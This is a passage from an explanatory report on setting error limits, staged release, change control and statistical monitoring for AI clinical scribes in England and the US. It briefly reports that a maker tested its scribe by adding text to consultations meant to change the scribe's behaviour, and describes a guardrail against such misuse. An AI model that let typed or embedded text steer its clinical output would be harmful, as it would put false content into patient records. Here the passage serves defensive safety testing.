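A stated error tolerance is therefore easier to defend than an unstated one, as long as it comes with reasons, protects small groups and does not end the search for improvements.

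### A specification for a scribe

Suppose a health service wants a scribe to draft notes of primary care consultations, which the doctor who was present will check and sign. Its doctors' own notes contain a major error 4% of the time and cause 400 harms per million notes, as in the earlier example. The service decides to accept no more than a quarter of that, or 100 harms per million. If doctors miss half of the major errors in drafts and 1% of the missed ones cause harm, up to 2% of drafts may contain a major error:

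100 / (1,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.01) = 2%

The service divides this equally between hallucinations and omissions, so that the scribe cannot meet one limit by failing the other.

| Part of the specification | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Error class | Major hallucinations: false or unsupported statements that could change diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them |
| Unit | One draft note, after the product's filters and before the doctor's edits |
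| Main limit | Major hallucinations in fewer than 1% of notes |
| Paired limit | Major omissions in fewer than 1% of notes |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit: in 3,000 randomly chosen notes, no more than 20 with a major hallucination and no more than 20 with a major omission |
| Subgroup limits | Fewer than 3% for each kind of error among children, telephone consultations and consultations with an interpreter: no more than 8 affected notes out of 500 in each group |
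| Listed errors | No invented allergies, no information from another patient and no invented instruction to stop a drug in the 3,000 notes; the doctor confirms every new allergy separately |
| Condition | Doctors miss no more than half of the major errors in a test at their normal working pace |

The sample is larger than the 1,950 notes that were enough for a single limit because a good scribe now has to pass two tests. If its true rate is 0.5% for each kind of error, and the two kinds occur independently, it has only a 67% chance of passing both with 1,950 notes. The chance rises to about 84% with 3,000 notes. The service would need still more notes if many came from the same doctors.

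The subgroup limits are looser because proving a rate below 1% in every group would take another few thousand notes for each, not because errors in children's notes matter less. The drawback of the rule on listed errors is that a scribe that makes one of these errors in 1 note out of 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

The specification's limits depend on the condition in the last row. If doctors miss 70% of major errors, as they did in the study of patient messages, the same harm budget allows a major error in only 1.4% of drafts, and each limit falls from 1% to about 0.7%.

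These limits would be hard to meet. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' review averaged 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions each, so a product with those rates would fail both tests. But the 4% assumed for the doctors' own notes may be too low. If reviewers held those notes to the same standard and found major errors in 20% of them, the service's limit of a quarter of current harm would be 5% of drafts for each kind of error.

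## Approving a system and monitoring it in use

When a scribe meets the specification, the result covers only one version, one task and review by doctors who were present at the consultation. The health service can write those limits into its approval. It can approve a particular version for drafting notes of primary care consultations, rather than the scribe in general. It can also require the doctor who held the consultation to check and sign each note, and set an error rate at which use must pause. A new version, task or form of review then needs a new decision.

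One British certificate already works partly in this way. According to TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026), on 24 June 2026 its product became the first ambient scribe certified as a Class IIa medical device. iatroX's *TORTUS Becomes the First UKCA Class IIa Ambient Voice Technology* reports that makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, can certify their own products, but Class IIa devices must be assessed by an independent Approved Body, in this case a company called Scarlet. According to X-on's *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification*, the certificate covers summaries, notes, referral letters and clinical codes, but not diagnosis or treatment advice, and a clinician must review every output.

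A pass-or-fail verdict should specify how people review the system's output, because changing that review can change the risk even if the software stays the same. In the AI Airlock, DeepX Health, which makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, explored whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming the tool's results. The MHRA points out that this could change the device's risk and classification even if the model stayed the same.

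### Four stages of release

A health service can expose patients to a new product gradually, and each stage can reveal problems that the one before could not:

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Reviewers check outputs from recorded or simulated cases | An error rate, including for rare and dangerous cases that testers choose |
| Silent running | The product processes live cases, but no clinician uses its output | Real accents, noise, interruptions and requests |
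| Limited release | A few clinicians use the product, and reviewers check many of the signed notes | The errors clinicians miss at their normal pace |
| Wider release | All approved users have it, and reviewers check a random sample | Rare errors, differences between sites and changes over time |

The service should set the conditions for moving to the next stage before the current one begins. Limited release is the first stage that can harm patients, so the number of doctors included matters. Suppose 20 doctors each write 100 notes a week with a scribe that turns out to make major errors in 3% of drafts. About 240 drafts would contain major errors in a month. If the service had started with all its doctors, who write 20,000 notes a week, about 2,400 would.

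### Two safeguards, offline and live

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes Tortus AI's account of how it used silent running to test its scribe's two safety mechanisms on live consultations. The hallucination filter, called the Shell, compares each fragment of a draft with the transcript and with anything the doctor typed. The Context Guardrail screens the doctor's typed text for misuse, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. The company ran the consultations through the scribe with each mechanism on and off, but did not store the data or change the notes that doctors received.

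An LLM judge then examined every unsupported fragment and decided whether it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If so, the note counted as containing possible out-of-scope content:

| Mechanisms switched on | Offline notes affected | Live notes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

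Both mechanisms had a clear effect offline, where the testers had added text to every consultation to try to change the scribe's behaviour. In live use, doctors typed something in only about 15% of consultations, which helps explain why the Context Guardrail had no significant effect there. The fall from 39% to 30% when the guardrail was added without the Shell is weak evidence of a benefit, because the average share of fragments affected barely changed (2.9% to 2.8%). With the Shell on, adding the guardrail went with a slight rise, from 17% to 20%. The Shell therefore accounts for the drop from 39% with neither mechanism to 20% with both.

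The Shell reduced the share of unsupported fragments in both settings, but proportionally more offline. The share fell from 2.1% to 0.3% offline, a reduction of 86%, and from 3.0% to 1.0% in live use, a reduction of two thirds. If the company had applied the offline reduction to live notes, it would have predicted a share of about 0.4%, less than half the actual figure.

The 39% does not mean that four notes in ten were dangerous. In the offline test, for example, the judge flagged a fragment that recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which nobody had given. That record is false, but it is a milder problem than an invented diagnosis. The figures also depend on a single LLM judge, with the weaknesses such judges have. The check the company used to measure the Shell also resembles the Shell itself. Both compare fragments with the source, so both may have missed some of the same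 errors.

The guardrail may still be worth keeping for the rare user who tries to misuse the scribe. Testers can't learn from routine cases how well the guardrail stops such attempts, so they need to try misusing the scribe themselves.

### Rules for changing a model

Approving one version is of limited use if the maker has to change the model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lists in advance the changes a maker may make and the tests each must pass. Under a formal scheme, the maker agrees the plan with a regulator or an Approved Body, and changes within it do not need a full new assessment.

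NHS England drew up such a plan for Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital stays. It covers changes to the prompts, the reference material, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. MHRA explains that the team also judges proposed changes by the measures it monitors in use, such as the hallucination rate and completeness. The team identifies which measures a change could affect, and the change does not go ahead if any of them misses its limit. This makes it harder for a developer to pick a flattering test after seeing how the new version performs.

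NHS England tried the plan on synthetic patient notes, and MHRA published the results with the TORTUS case. The team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It expected completeness and groundedness (how well the source supports the summary) to get significantly better, and no measure to get significantly worse. Completeness and conciseness improved, but groundedness did not change significantly. Readability got worse, apparently because the newer model fit more information into its summaries.

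Applied strictly, those criteria would have blocked the change. NHS England instead took the result as evidence that the measures can detect a new model and that people must interpret the results. That is reasonable for readability, since a fuller summary may be worth some extra effort to read. But limits do little to protect patients if developers can reinterpret them after a failure. The plan should state which measures block a change and which only prompt a review. It should also avoid criteria that a good version cannot meet. When the team ran one set of notes 500 times, groundedness stayed at its maximum of 1.0. If the old model also scored 1.0 in the comparison, the new one could not have scored higher.

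In the prompt tests, telling the model to write as a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, and telling it to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable. Editing two or three sentences of a prompt can therefore measurably change the output, which is a good reason to test prompt changes as well as new models.

Unplanned changes were harder to detect. The team introduced an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes, and none of the measures changed. The surrounding text gave the model enough information to write a summary, and the judge had no more information about the disease than the model did. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details from the notes. NHS England concluded that watching for unfamiliar inputs and collecting feedback quickly from users would detect such changes better.

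One source of feedback is how much clinicians edit each draft. In a related project, clinicians' edits reflected a model change that had made the drafts worse. If clinicians start editing less, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may be checking them less. Planting errors in some drafts can help distinguish these explanations.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the plan allows the team to return to an earlier version or to summaries written by hand. The team would suspend the tool locally if the fix concerned only some users, and everywhere if it concerned the whole system.

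Draft British regulations published in 2026 recognise change control plans, but only for products that an Approved Body oversees. NHS England intends to self-certify Safe Summarisation, the tool used to test the idea, as a Class I device, so these provisions would not cover it.

### How long a rise in errors takes to detect

Suppose a scribe makes major errors in 1% of notes when it is released, and reviewers check 200 random notes a week. They expect two affected notes a week, but chance alone will produce weeks with none and weeks with five. A control chart shows how far the count can move before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

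200 × 0.01 + 3 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 6.2

The chart therefore raises an alarm when reviewers find seven or more affected notes in a week. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every 233 weeks.

If an update doubles the rate to 2%, reviewers will find an average of four affected notes a week, which is still well below the limit. The chance of finding seven or more is 11% in any week, so the alarm takes nine weeks on average to go off. There is about an even chance that it goes off within six weeks, and a 10% chance that it still hasn't after 20.

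The chart is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time. A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives. In one common form, called a CUSUM, reviewers keep a running total. Each week they add the number of affected notes and subtract 3, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. They raise an alarm when the total reaches 5. If four weeks bring 4, 5, 3 and 5 affected notes, the total goes 1, 3, 3, 5, and they raise the alarm in the fourth week, although no week's count reached seven.

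The 3 comes from asking how much better a 2% rate explains the week's results than a 1% rate does. For x affected notes out of 200, the evidence in favour of 2% is

x × ln(0.02/0.01) + (200 − x) × ln(0.98/0.99)

which is zero when x is about 2.9. More affected notes than that point towards the higher rate, and fewer point towards the lower one.

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 1% to 2% |
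|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 200 notes a week | 4.5 years | 9.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, 200 notes a week | 3.8 years | 5.2 weeks |
| Control chart, 800 notes a week | 5.4 years | 2.3 weeks |

If the service writes 20,000 notes a week, a doubled rate adds 200 notes with a major error every week. About 1,800 extra notes would accumulate before the control chart raised an alarm, compared with about 1,000 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM requires no extra reviewing, so there is little reason to rely on the chart alone.

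Neither method can identify the cause of the rise, which could be a new model, a faulty microphone, a winter surge of complicated patients or a stricter reviewer. The service should decide in advance what to do while it investigates. For example, it might return to the previous version immediately if an alarm follows an update. For planned updates, it can avoid most of the delay by running the old and new versions on the same consultations before anyone uses the new one.

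### Detectable changes and important changes

NHS England compared versions of Safe Summarisation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the point where the distributions of two sets of scores differ most. With n summaries from each version, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if the largest gap exceeds roughly

1.36 × √(2/n)

The result depends as much on the size of the test as on how the change would affect patients. With 100 summaries from each version, the new version fails only if the gap exceeds 19 percentage points, so an update that ruined one summary in ten could easily pass. With 10,000 from each, a gap of 2 points is enough to fail it, so a harmless change of style could block a useful update.

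Monitoring has the same problem. Software that grades 40,000 notes a week could detect a rise in the error rate from 1.0% to 1.2% within a week, even if all the extra errors were untidy headings. A much more dangerous change could go unnoticed. Suppose the share of notes containing an invented instruction to stop a drug rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. A service that writes 20,000 notes a week would produce about one such note a week, but reviewers who check 200 notes a week would find one about every two years. To catch errors this rare, the service has to search every note for instructions to stop a drug and rely on reports from staff and patients.

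An acceptable average can also hide important changes in performance. One example discussed in the AI Airlock was Octopath, a tool that examines tissue slides for cancer. Its sensitivity was about 91%, above the 90% minimum, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed.

The service should therefore first identify the smallest change that would alter its decision, such as a doubling of major errors, and then choose a sample large enough to detect that change in an acceptable time. The MHRA similarly recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

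### Oversight of scribes in England

In England, several patients have noticed AI scribe errors that a health professional had missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, reported this in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), which draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from patients. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary.

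*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), a press article from the end of August, gives further examples. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because an AI scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

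These accounts cannot provide an error rate, since people who have a bad experience are more likely to report it. Healthwatch England acknowledges that it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. Patients can only help with monitoring if they know a scribe is being used, and nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment were not aware of one, though some of them may have seen clinicians who did not use one. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the output.

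Stanciuc also reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. This conflicts with the certificate that TORTUS announced two months earlier, and with Tortus AI's statement that most scribes are self-certified Class I devices. The sources may disagree partly because they define regulation differently. A maker that certifies its own Class I product has legal duties, including monitoring, but no Approved Body checks whether it fulfils them. NHS England's list of suppliers, which had 19 companies in January, also relies on self-certification, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). It is therefore safer to conclude that few scribes have been independently assessed than that none is a regulated device.

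Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on how clinicians should check summaries and where patients can raise problems. A single place to report errors would also help with monitoring, because a fault that looks isolated in one surgery may be recurring in hundreds.

### FDA's pilot

The United States is testing a more deliberate form of early release. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* began accepting statements of interest in January 2026. For selected companies, FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing. The pilot covers digital health devices in general, but some of the products use generative AI.

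The exemption applies only to care under one federal payment programme for long-term conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk. FDA expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It suggests that applicants supply safety data, a plan for monitoring real-world performance and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months. It also expects them to apply for normal authorisation later, using the data they collect.

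FDA announced the first participant, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, on 22 July. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* lists three more: Limbic, SonderMind and Cadence. Limbic's product delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

FDA looks for evidence of adequate safety before it selects a company for its TEMPO pilot, so Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) goes too far in describing the pilot as letting medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later. However, FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for their uses in the pilot.

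Critics also object that the companies largely define their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science. Innolitics found that only Limbic had published much about its study designs, so outsiders can't easily judge those limits. Reports every six months would be too slow to catch a sudden rise in errors, so patients depend mainly on each company's own monitoring.

### The case for and against early release

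Supporters of early release argue that patients lose when a good product arrives late. Suppose doctors' own notes contain a major error 4% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a scribe would halve that. In a service that writes a million notes a year, each month of delay would mean about 1,700 more notes with a major error. Supporters also argue that real use provides evidence that laboratories cannot. The TORTUS results support this, because offline testing overstated the value of both safeguards.

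The same arithmetic counts against early release if the scribe is bad. If it makes major errors in 6% of notes, each month of use adds about 1,700 affected notes, and those patients did not choose to take part in a test. In an offline test of 500 notes, reviewers would expect to find 10 affected notes at a rate of 2% and 30 at a rate of 6%, so the test would almost always distinguish the two scribes. They could finish it in a few weeks. Skipping it would save patients very little time and could expose them to errors that it would have found.

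Silent running further weakens the case for early release, because it tests a system on real consultations without putting anyone at risk. But it cannot show how often tired doctors miss a false sentence, or whether patients follow a chatbot's bad advice. Answering those questions requires real use, and a limited release with close review is a reasonable way to do it. The case for early release is therefore strongest for products whose main risks depend on how people respond to them, provided that errors are unlikely to cause serious harm before someone can correct them. It is weak for a scribe that nobody has yet tested on a few hundred recorded consultations.
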